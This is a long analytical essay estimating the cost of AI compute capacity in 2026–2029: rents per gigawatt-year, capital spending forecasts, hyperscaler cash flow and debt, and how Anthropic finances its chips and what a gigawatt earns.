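Whether an owner earns more from a long contract depends on how long the shortage lasts. A five-year contract at $20 billion a year brings in $100 billion. An owner who instead charges $45 billion a year during the shortage and $12 billion a year afterwards, roughly the owner's cost, earns more than that over five years if the shortage lasts longer than about 15 months. Tenants pay twice as much for short contracts as for long ones, which suggests that they expect prices to fall, since otherwise they would lock in the lower price.

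### A check from OpenAI's spending

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the usual range that doesn't rely on price lists. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, and outside forecasters expect it to finish the year with 5–6 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI.

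The simplest estimate of capacity over a year is the average of that year's first and last figures. For 2025 that is 1.25 gigawatts, and $16 billion ÷ 1.25 is $12.8 billion per gigawatt-year. The table repeats this calculation for 2026. Its last column assumes that capacity grew by the same percentage every month, which puts more of the growth late in the year.

| Year | Spending | Capacity, start to end | Price, simple average | Price, steady percentage growth |
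|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16 billion | 0.6 to 1.9 GW | $12.8 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 2026, low forecast | $50 billion | 1.9 to 5 GW | $14.5 billion | $15.6 billion |
| 2026, high forecast | $50 billion | 1.9 to 6 GW | $12.7 billion | $14.0 billion |

Nearly all of these fall within $10–15 billion. But data centres open in large steps, and averaging two year-end capacity figures doesn't account for when during the year they opened. OpenAI would have paid $8.4 billion per gigawatt-year if all of its new capacity in 2025 had opened on 1 January, and almost $27 billion if it had all opened on 31 December. Neither is likely, but a few large sites opening in the autumn instead of the spring would change the price per gigawatt-year by several billion dollars.

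OpenAI described its figures as data-centre power capacity, which may mean facility power. If so, the 2025 price is about $16.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, assuming a PUE of 1.3. The 2026 rows are weaker evidence than the 2025 row because each is a spending plan divided by a forecast.

Even so, it is hard to get from these numbers to $40 billion or more. OpenAI was using far more capacity than SpaceX rents out, and on average it was paying close to the usual price.

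### What Anthropic has committed to pay

A company has to disclose its large financial commitments before it lists its shares in the United States. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator on 26 October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that total and a plan for Anthropic to set up its own data centres.

An amended version on 10 November gave a larger figure of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This figure covers all kinds of purchase and lease obligations, so the two totals may not measure the same thing. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of it in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

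The $70.7 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay over the next twelve months would rent an average of 4.7–7.1 gigawatts at $10–15 billion per gigawatt-year. That fits Patel's forecast that Anthropic will finish 2026 with more than 5 gigawatts. At SpaceX's price of $50 billion per gigawatt-year, the same money would rent only 1.4 gigawatts, which is what Anthropic reportedly had at the end of 2025. So most of its commitments must be at much lower prices.

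Patel's figures imply that Anthropic will have about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027. The $70.7 billion would not be enough to rent that much, so Anthropic would need to sign more contracts or rent more on terms that let it cancel.

Anthropic's plan for its own data centres makes sense at these prices. Patel suggested that Anthropic would borrow at 20% to build capacity before it would rent from SpaceX at $50 billion a year. At that interest rate, a site that costs $50 billion to build would cost about $15.5 billion a year, less than a third of the rent. But Anthropic would have to wait for the site to be built.

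### How far prices rose in 2026, and what could move them

The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% between the start of the year and May, according to Epoch AI, which thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Short-term prices kept rising after May. According to Deutsche Bank's figures, SpaceX's undisclosed customers pay about 20% more per megawatt than Google agreed to pay in June.

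Rental prices could rise further. Patel says that if OpenAI and Anthropic want 70–80% of the capacity added in 2028, they will have to pay $25–50 billion per gigawatt-year to outbid everyone else. Suppliers could also raise their prices once they see what their customers are earning, as memory companies already have, and local bans on data centres would reduce supply.

Higher interest rates would affect the rent less than a shortage, which can add more than $30 billion a year. Patel thinks Meta, which recently borrowed at 5–6%, might be willing to pay 8%. If an owner financed the whole $50 billion site with debt, an increase from 5.5% to 8% would add about $0.8 billion a year to its cost.

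If rental prices fall, the most likely cause is new supply. Goldman Sachs argues that Google rents from SpaceX only because it can't build fast enough, and that the premium will disappear when Google's own sites catch up. SpaceX is also adding supply, and Goldman expects its capacity to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026 to about 7 at the end of 2027 and 10.6 at the end of 2028.

Demand could weaken too. Alexander Haissl of the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn, who recommends selling CoreWeave and Nebius shares, argues that labs will stop renting chips for training if investors stop funding them. Patel worries that governments could stop the labs from releasing their best models, in which case the labs would earn less from each gigawatt and couldn't outbid other customers.

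Patel also gives a reason to think rents won't fall far below $10 billion. Anyone can rent a rack of GB300s at the usual price, install a free Chinese model such as Kimi and sell its output at a profit, so capacity offered for less would quickly be rented. This argument depends on the price of the output, which competition would also push down in a glut. An owner who had already paid for the chips would then do better to accept any rent above operating costs, about $0.9 billion a year, than to leave them idle.

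## Adding the parts up to a yearly total

The yearly bill is $10–15 billion for each gigawatt running, and the yearly investment is the cost of building the gigawatts added that year. A reasonable range for the building cost is $45–50 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The low end is Bernstein's October estimate for Rubin systems, and the high end is Dylan Patel's round figure for 2026.

The table applies these prices to three cases. The first uses Amodei's series as capacity running, the second uses the same series as capacity added, and the third uses Patel's forecast of additions. The last two start from the 30 gigawatts of AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Where a forecast is a range, the table uses its midpoint.

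| Case | Quantity | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, running | Capacity at year-end | 12.5 GW | 35 GW | 100 GW | 300 GW |
| | Yearly bill | $0.1–0.2 trillion | $0.4–0.5 trillion | $1.0–1.5 trillion | $3.0–4.5 trillion |
| | Yearly investment | $0.4 trillion | $1.0–1.1 trillion | $2.9–3.3 trillion | $9–10 trillion |
| Amodei, added | Capacity at year-end | 42.5 GW | 77.5 GW | 177.5 GW | 477.5 GW |
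| | Yearly bill | $0.4–0.6 trillion | $0.8–1.2 trillion | $1.8–2.7 trillion | $4.8–7.2 trillion |
| | Yearly investment | $0.6 trillion | $1.6–1.8 trillion | $4.5–5.0 trillion | $13.5–15 trillion |
| Patel, added | Capacity at year-end | 60 GW | 110 GW | 180 GW | 275 GW |
| | Yearly bill | $0.6–0.9 trillion | $1.1–1.7 trillion | $1.8–2.7 trillion | $2.8–4.1 trillion |
| | Yearly investment | $1.4–1.5 trillion | $2.3–2.5 trillion | $3.2–3.5 trillion | $4.3–4.8 trillion |

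All three bills pass $2.5 trillion in 2029, even at $10 billion per gigawatt-year. The investment figures for that year differ much more. Patel's additions would cost less than $5 trillion, while adding 300 gigawatts in a single year would cost $13.5–15 trillion.

The bills in the table are yearly rates at the end of December. Capacity opens throughout the year, so customers and owners pay less than that over the calendar year. Based on the average of capacity at the start and end of the year, the 2029 bill is $2–3 trillion in the first case, $3.3–4.9 trillion in the second and $2.3–3.4 trillion in the third.

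The starting figure of 30 gigawatts is facility power, while Patel's additions are IT power. Starting from 23 gigawatts of IT power instead would lower each year's cost by $70–105 billion, which matters in 2026 but hardly at all in 2029.

### Why the two totals can't be added

In Patel's case, the bill and the investment for 2028 add up to $5–6 trillion, but that sum counts much of the same equipment twice because most of the bill repays the cost of building. For a $50 billion site, repaying that cost with a return takes $10.7 billion of the $11.6 billion yearly cost.

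Investment is larger than the bill in every year of the table because the industry is growing so fast. At the middle of both price ranges, building a gigawatt costs 3.8 times its yearly cost, so the bill exceeds investment only when running capacity is more than 3.8 times the year's additions. In Patel's case, running capacity is 2.9 times additions in 2029. If additions then stayed at 95 gigawatts a year and no old capacity closed, the bill would pass investment in 2030.

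### Paying for buildings and power before the chips

Multiplying a year's additions by their cost assumes that owners pay for everything in the year a site opens. In practice they pay for the building earlier than the chips, and for the power plant earlier still. If owners buy buildings one year ahead:

*investment this year = IT cost × gigawatts added this year + building cost × gigawatts added next year*

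Of the $50 billion that a one-gigawatt site costs, about $38 billion is for IT equipment and $12 billion is for the building and everything else. Patel expects 70 gigawatts of additions in 2028 and about 95 in 2029. If owners pay for the IT equipment in the year a site opens and for the rest a year earlier, investment in 2028 would be (38 × 70) + (12 × 95), or $3.8 trillion. It would be $3.5 trillion if they paid for everything in the year of opening.

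Faster growth makes the difference larger. If Amodei's series gives the gigawatts added each year, owners in 2028 would be buying chips for 100 gigawatts and buildings for 300, and would spend $7.4 trillion that year instead of $5 trillion.

In August, Dylan Patel used a steeper example, in which the industry adds 100 gigawatts in one year, 150 the next and 200 the year after. Dwarkesh Patel had put the cost of the first 100 gigawatts at $5 trillion. Dylan Patel thought actual spending would be $7–10 trillion, because developers would also be paying for the next year's buildings and the following year's power plants.

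The lower end of that range is easier to reproduce. Buildings for 150 gigawatts cost $1.8 trillion at $12 billion per gigawatt. On-site generators for 200 gigawatts cost another $0.7–0.9 trillion at the prices in Bernstein's 2025 estimate. With $5 trillion of IT equipment, the total is about $7.6 trillion. For the total to reach $10 trillion, power would have to cost $16 billion per gigawatt, several times the price of those generators.

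He also said that the usual $40–50 billion per gigawatt covers only servers and networking, though earlier in the year he had given $50 billion for a whole site. If his August description is right, a complete site costs $52–62 billion, and every investment figure in the scenario table should be about 15–25% higher. But his own forecast for 2028 implies a lower price. He expects just over $2.5 trillion of IT spending that year, or about $36 billion for each of the 70 gigawatts.

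Patel puts spending in 2028 at $3–4 trillion, including data centres, energy and suppliers' own factories. The investment in the scenario table is narrower because it excludes chip factories. His firm models about $11 trillion of capital spending over the six years from 2024 to 2029, which is less than Amodei's 300 gigawatts of additions would cost in 2029 alone.

The $11 trillion total also limits how much spending Patel can expect in 2029. He estimates a little over $1 trillion for 2026 and about $2 trillion for 2027, and the hyperscalers spent around $0.7 trillion in 2024 and 2025 together. That leaves roughly $7 trillion for 2028 and 2029. If $3–4 trillion is spent in 2028, about the same amount is left for 2029, although he expects the industry to add about a third more gigawatts that year. Either his model has costs per gigawatt falling, or the $11 trillion excludes some of the factories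 and power plants in his 2028 figure.

Building ahead changes when owners pay but not the total they pay. It also lowers spending in a year when additions are about to fall. If additions fell from 95 gigawatts in one year to 50 in the next, owners would spend $4.2 trillion in the first year, because they would need fewer buildings for the year ahead. Multiplying 95 gigawatts by the cost per gigawatt would give $4.75 trillion.

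### What the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published after their third-quarter results. Those plans total up to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. The article gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies, which leaves $88 billion for the fifth, presumably Oracle.

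The market research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, adding ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five American ones. In October it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

The two totals are consistent once we exclude the Chinese companies. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that the five American companies made up nearly 90% of the total in TrendForce's August forecast. Ninety per cent of $957 billion is $861 billion, 4% above the companies' own plans.

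The date of a forecast affects the total more than which companies it covers. Early in 2026, BloombergNEF expected 14 data-centre operators to spend close to $750 billion that year. Five of them alone now plan to spend more than that. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) put 2026 spending above $520 billion for the same companies as its current forecast, except ByteDance. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had raised the figure to $830 billion by May, and it has since gone up by another $127 billion. Wall Street analysts' consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 also rose, from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

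Leases also make company totals hard to compare. Epoch AI counts only the cash that companies pay for property and equipment. A broader measure adds new finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but require little cash at signing. This measure can count a site twice if a cloud company builds it and a hyperscaler leases it. Arnold found that the leases hyperscalers signed with smaller cloud companies in the six months to March could be worth more than $100 billion.

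### How much of the spending is for AI

Hyperscalers also buy ordinary servers, and Amazon builds warehouses, so only part of their spending goes to AI. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro* (2026) puts that part at about 75%, but the figure comes from a table that an AI search engine generated, so it needs checking.

One check is TrendForce's forecast that AI servers will bring in about $479 billion in 2026. Racks are 68% of the cost of a site in Bernstein's breakdown, so this implies about $706 billion of AI investment, or 74% of what the nine companies are spending. The match is partly luck, because the forecast includes servers bought by other companies, but an AI share of around three-quarters is plausible.

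Three-quarters of $828 billion is about $620 billion. Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI infrastructure spending at $861 billion in 2026, according to Eastmoney's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* (2026). The remaining $240 billion or so would plausibly come from the Chinese companies, SpaceX, CoreWeave and other builders of AI data centres.

Some of the increase in spending pays for higher prices and adds no gigawatts. TrendForce estimated in May that rising component prices accounted for roughly $25 billion, or 13%, of the $190 billion Microsoft then planned to spend. If the same share applied to all nine companies, their 106% increase in 2026 would be about 79% at constant prices, within the 70–90% range for growth in the gigawatts added each year.

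TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates a far larger effect, with memory and flash storage making up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares are hard to believe. Bernstein puts memory and storage at 16% of the cost of a Rubin site. And 68% of the $1.5 trillion in capital spending for 2027 is about $1 trillion, more than the $920 billion TrendForce expects buyers to spend on complete AI servers that year. TrendForce may be counting memory that the companies pay for in other ways, but its two forecasts are inconsistent as published.

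Even without those shares, TrendForce's forecast implies that the average price of an AI server will rise by about 40% in 2027, with revenue growing by more than 90% and shipments by almost 36%. Part of that increase is because newer racks hold more chips and draw more power. TrendForce also attributes part of the higher spending to advance payments that suppliers demand to guarantee deliveries. Like early payments for buildings, these raise spending before any capacity opens.

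### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasts of 2027 spending mostly fall between $1.1 trillion and $2 trillion, and much of the difference comes from which companies they count. In September, Goldman expected the five American hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion, when the consensus was $1.1 trillion, according to Eastmoney's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). S&P Global Ratings adds SpaceX and expects the six companies to spend more than $1.3 trillion, according to Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). TrendForce counts nine companies and forecasts just over $1.5 trillion.

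Goldman also has two worldwide figures for 2027. In November it put AI investment at $1.8 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026), and in December it put AI infrastructure spending at $1.34 trillion. The November figure presumably covers more than data centres.

| Forecast | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
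| Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Goldman, September (Eastmoney) | Five US hyperscalers | – | $1.2 trillion | – |
| S&P Global Ratings (Gibson) | The five and SpaceX | – | Over $1.3 trillion | – |
| TrendForce, October (EconoTimes) | The five and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | – |
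| Goldman, December (Eastmoney) | AI infrastructure worldwide | $861 billion | $1.34 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| Goldman, November (EconoTimes) | All AI investment worldwide | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion | – |
| Patel, August | AI buildout worldwide | Just over $1 trillion | About $2 trillion | $3–4 trillion |

The forecasts diverge in 2028. The analysts' consensus in the first row stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 through 2030, while Goldman expects worldwide spending to rise by half in 2028. S&P Global Ratings is closer to the consensus, since it generally assumes in its models that spending growth slows that year.

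The consensus forecast of flat spending in 2028 is weak evidence that spending won't rise, because analysts have repeatedly forecast a sharp slowdown for the following year and then raised their figures as the year approached. In June, for example, they expected hyperscalers to spend about $920 billion in 2027, and by September they expected $1.1 trillion. This record doesn't prove that spending will rise in 2028.

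Goldman's December forecast is the most useful check on the scenario table because it gives both gigawatts and dollars. It predicts that the industry will deploy about 20 gigawatts in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028. Dividing the forecast spending by the gigawatts gives $43 billion per gigawatt in 2026, $38 billion in 2027 and $35 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure is close to the $45–50 billion in the scenario table. The decline is surprising because chip and memory prices are rising. A shift towards cheaper custom chips could explain some of it, and if growth slows, owners would spend less on the next year's buildings.

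Goldman's forecast additions would bring the total from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 142 at the end of 2028, for a yearly bill of $1.4–2.1 trillion, about a fifth less than in Patel's case. Goldman considers only about 35 of the 57 gigawatts for 2028 relatively low-risk, and the rest depends on projects that haven't started construction. Without those projects, the bill would be $1.2–1.8 trillion.

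Patel's 30 gigawatts for 2026 would cost $1.4–1.5 trillion at the table's prices, well above the "little bit over a trillion dollars" he gives for that year's spending. His figure probably includes some ordinary cloud capacity, and Google and Amazon pay less for their chips than Nvidia's customers do. Goldman's 20 gigawatts would cost $0.9–1.0 trillion, which fits the observed spending better. Amodei's 10–15 gigawatts would cost about $0.6 trillion, so his figure is too low for the whole industry's additions by this measure as well.

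### Spending as a share of output

Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI. This includes computing not used for AI. AI accounted for about 0.8% of GDP, out of a total that Epoch AI first published as 1.5%, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026).

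Epoch AI separates out AI spending by extending the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and counting everything above it as AI. It then adds official figures for data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking. The total leaves out American companies' spending abroad and may include some computer spending that has nothing to do with AI.

*The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) gives a higher share for the same quarter. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reported about $150 billion of capital spending, including spending outside the United States, which is equivalent to roughly 2% of US GDP. About 70% of hyperscaler spending is in the United States, so the American part would be about 1.4% of GDP. Neither percentage measures how much AI adds to American production, because much of the equipment is imported.

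Klein's figures imply a US GDP of about $30 trillion a year. World output is around $120 trillion. The next table uses both figures, with 70% of the investment assumed to take place in the United States.

| Investment | Amount | Share of world output | US part as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Goldman | $0.86 trillion | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 2027, Goldman | $1.34 trillion | 1.1% | 3.1% |
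| 2028, Goldman | $2.01 trillion | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 2028, Patel | $3–4 trillion | 2.5–3.3% | 7–9% |
| 2029, Patel's additions | $4.3–4.8 trillion | 3.6–4.0% | 10–11% |
| 2029, Amodei's series as additions | $13.5–15 trillion | 11–13% | 32–35% |

If the economy grows by 5% a year in current prices, the 2029 shares will be about a seventh lower.

Goldman's 2.0% for 2026 is well above the 0.8% that Juniewicz found for AI in the first quarter. Timing explains part of the gap, since the five companies spent at a yearly rate of $600 billion in that quarter but plan to spend up to $828 billion over the whole year. Advance payments may explain some of the rest, because companies make them before any equipment reaches a data centre.

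In June, Goldman's Ryan Hammond calculated that hyperscalers would spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 if additional AI investment reached 2–3% of GDP, as investment did during the American railway and car industry booms. He put the upper limit at $1.4 trillion, based on the companies' cash flow and what the bond market could absorb (described in 龙, 2026, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). On Goldman's latest figures, American AI investment would pass the top of that 2–3% range in 2027, and Patel's forecast for 2028 would be two to three times the top of the range.

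The buildout has also raised the five hyperscalers' share of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, and analysts expect it to reach 52% by 2028 (S&P Global, 2026).

Adding 300 gigawatts would take investment equal to a third of American GDP, which would require a very different economy from today's. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that the size of the economy limits the amount of computing. If his series counts yearly additions, that limit would already matter by 2029. If he meant running capacity, the investment that year would still be $9–10 trillion.

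### The input that matters most

Varying the growth of annual additions across its plausible range changes the 2029 totals more than varying any other input. The table starts from Patel's case at the middle of both price ranges and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Bill at the end of 2029 | Investment in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| Additions stay at 30 GW a year | $1.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
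| Additions double every year from 30 GW | $6.0 trillion | $11.4 trillion |
| Yearly cost of $10 billion per GW | $2.8 trillion | No change |
| Yearly cost of $15 billion per GW | $4.1 trillion | No change |
| Building cost of $40 billion per GW | No change | $3.8 trillion |
| Building cost of $60 billion per GW | No change | $5.7 trillion |
| Gigawatts measure facility power, PUE of 1.3 | $2.6 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

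If additions double every year instead of staying flat, the bill for 2029 is about three times as large and investment that year is eight times as large. Investment is more sensitive because it depends only on the capacity added that year, while the bill also covers capacity from earlier years, including the 30 gigawatts that already existed.

Price could matter as much as growth if the shortage of capacity lasts. Patel thinks the two largest labs might have to bid $25 billion or more per gigawatt-year. If every customer paid $25 billion in 2029, the total bill in his scenario would be $6.9 trillion, more than if additions doubled every year. Every customer is unlikely to pay that much, because much of the capacity will still be under older, cheaper contracts, and owners who use their own machines pay only what the machines cost.

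## Who pays, and what could stop the spending

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have paid for most of the buildout with money from older businesses such as advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, around the third quarter of that year. Capital spending was growing 70% a year, and operating cash flow was growing 23%.

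The five Big Tech companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of the year and took in $542.9 billion from operations, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, went from a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $14 billion, the first deficit in data going back to 2011.

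The deficit arose in the third quarter. Amazon's free cash flow was about −$33.5 billion, Alphabet's −$9.1 billion, Meta's −$2.1 billion and Microsoft's +$18.6 billion (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Those four were $26.1 billion short in that quarter, so the group was probably still in surplus at the end of June.

Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were too late. On the trends in June, Alphabet would have gone into deficit in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both already have. A $5.2 billion European fine explains part of Alphabet's deficit, but the larger cause is that spending sped up. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the third-quarter capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. Microsoft would have spent more if some outside suppliers hadn't delivered capacity late.

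A company can run a cash deficit and still report a profit, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Epoch AI noted in June that all five companies were profitable. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities. But S&P Global Ratings expects the five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, 王 reports.

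The companies first responded by cutting purchases of their own shares. These buybacks fell from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over the nine months, which freed $68 billion. The companies can't free that much again, because only $13.6 billion of buybacks and $37 billion of dividends are left to cut.

### Bonds, shares and $5 trillion of debt

The next source of money is outside investors. The five largest hyperscalers issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, about a third of their capital spending that year, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The price of insuring their bonds against default has risen as they have borrowed more. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017.

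Hyperscalers are also selling shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion in equity before its cash flow turned negative. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about $41 billion from shares and debt, more than four times its cash flow deficit for that quarter.

Dylan Patel expects far more borrowing. His firm models roughly $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 through 2029, with $6 trillion coming from cash and $5 trillion from debt. Hyperscalers borrowed about $336 billion between January 2025 and June 2026. If other companies borrowed the same amount, more than $4 trillion would still have to be borrowed over the next three and a half years. That is about $1.2 trillion a year, or three times the hyperscalers' pace in early 2026.

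Patel thinks chip companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom will supply some of the money, along with funds that usually invest in infrastructure such as bridges. Most of the rest would have to come from people who now buy government bonds or lend to homebuyers, and they will want a higher return to switch, so everyone else who borrows would pay more interest. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would, over five years, lift the US government's interest payments from 20% to 25% of tax revenue. He expects heavily indebted countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria to default if rates rise a lot.

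Higher interest rates would do less damage to the data centres, since a few extra percentage points would cost little compared with the rents that labs now pay. The danger to the buildout is political. Dylan Patel expects companies to build fewer gigawatts than the returns would justify, partly because of other borrowers' anger and consumers' and politicians' dislike of AI.

### How Anthropic finances its chips

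Frontier labs have short track records and few assets, so they find it harder to borrow than hyperscalers do. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By the following summer, other companies had borrowed almost $50 billion to build the infrastructure.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems. According to Epoch AI, AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent pays the interest and repays the debt. Investors provide the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

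The funding comes in layers. 董 reports the size of the last layer, which makes a division of Apollo the owner of the platform.

| Layer | Amount | Return | Protection if Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 debt | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| A2 debt | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| B debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid after A1 and A2, no guarantee |
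| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Repaid last |

If Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the racks sold for $17.25 billion, half of what the platform had borrowed, the A1 and A2 investors would receive all the proceeds. Broadcom would owe them the missing $12.75 billion, and the B investors and the owner would get nothing. Broadcom's liability is capped at $29 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found the same figure in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by tracing the deal through four other companies' filings.

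Broadcom designs the chips with Google and profits from every rack, so it has a reason to take this risk. Its guarantee makes the debt much cheaper. The A2 investors accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B investors do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that gap as the most the guarantee could be worth, because the A2 investors are also repaid first.

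The $15.2 billion of building loans work in a similar way, with Google as the guarantor. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf builds the data centre and the cloud company Fluidstack rents it for ten years on Anthropic's behalf. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can take over the lease. The lenders still charge 7.75%, probably because construction could run late and Google's support has conditions.

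A second chip deal is nearly twice as large. On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom equipment that another special-purpose company will lease to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom again supports only the debt with the first claim.

In March, Broadcom also agreed to let an Anthropic subsidiary postpone up to $42 billion of chip rent by issuing notes instead of paying cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of postponed rent grows to $1.56 billion in five years.

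### Is finance the limit yet?

Epoch AI concluded from the first deal that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth. Investors arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and they lent $4.5 billion of it without a guarantee. Broadcom and its partners plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for the labs through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost about $690 billion.

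That was in August. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell more than 12%, their largest one-day drop ever. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors' worries included financing and returns on AI spending, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

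The sell-off made it more expensive for AI companies to raise money by issuing shares, but it hasn't shut them out of the stock or debt markets. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), and SpaceX signed its lease for up to $51.3 billion of GPUs on 1 December, at about 8.28%.

OpenAI's revenue is a more serious problem for Epoch AI's argument, which assumes that the labs keep growing. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". In the third quarter, the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter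 as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In August, Dylan Patel had thought it might start making a profit that quarter.

OpenAI's revenue has been flat for only two months, and it has still doubled since February. Epoch AI's conclusion looks right for Anthropic and for any borrower with a guarantor like Broadcom. It is less certain for a lab that has stopped growing, because lenders are relying on revenue the lab doesn't have yet.

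### What a gigawatt earns

Patel says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt, against a cost of $10–15 billion. The profit is probably smaller than that gap suggests, because by his estimate labs use only about 40% of their capacity to serve customers. The rest goes to research and training, which bring in no revenue until a new model is on sale.

If the $50 billion applies only to the serving part, a lab earns 0.4 × $50 billion, or $20 billion, per gigawatt of its total capacity. After paying for the computing, it has $5–10 billion per gigawatt left for staff and everything else.

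Anthropic's accounts support this reading. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its spending on compute and infrastructure at 55% of that, or about $9 billion. Anthropic therefore took in $1.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. If a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, that is $18–27 billion of annual revenue for each gigawatt of total capacity.

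Kahn gives higher costs from the same prospectus: $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development. On those figures, a gigawatt earned $13–20 billion, and only a fifth of the computing budget went to serving customers. The first set of numbers is probably more accurate, because it matches reports, cited by Epoch AI, that compute spending was about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second.

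OpenAI does much worse by this measure. Forecasters expect it to have 5–6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so its $50 billion of annualised revenue works out to $8–10 billion per gigawatt. That would barely cover the cost of its computing, if at all.

These averages also limit what labs can pay in rent. A lab that earns $20 billion per gigawatt would lose money if it paid $25 billion per gigawatt for all of its capacity. It can pay SpaceX's prices for a small part of that capacity as long as customers are waiting for more, because an extra gigawatt used only to serve customers brings in the full $50 billion.

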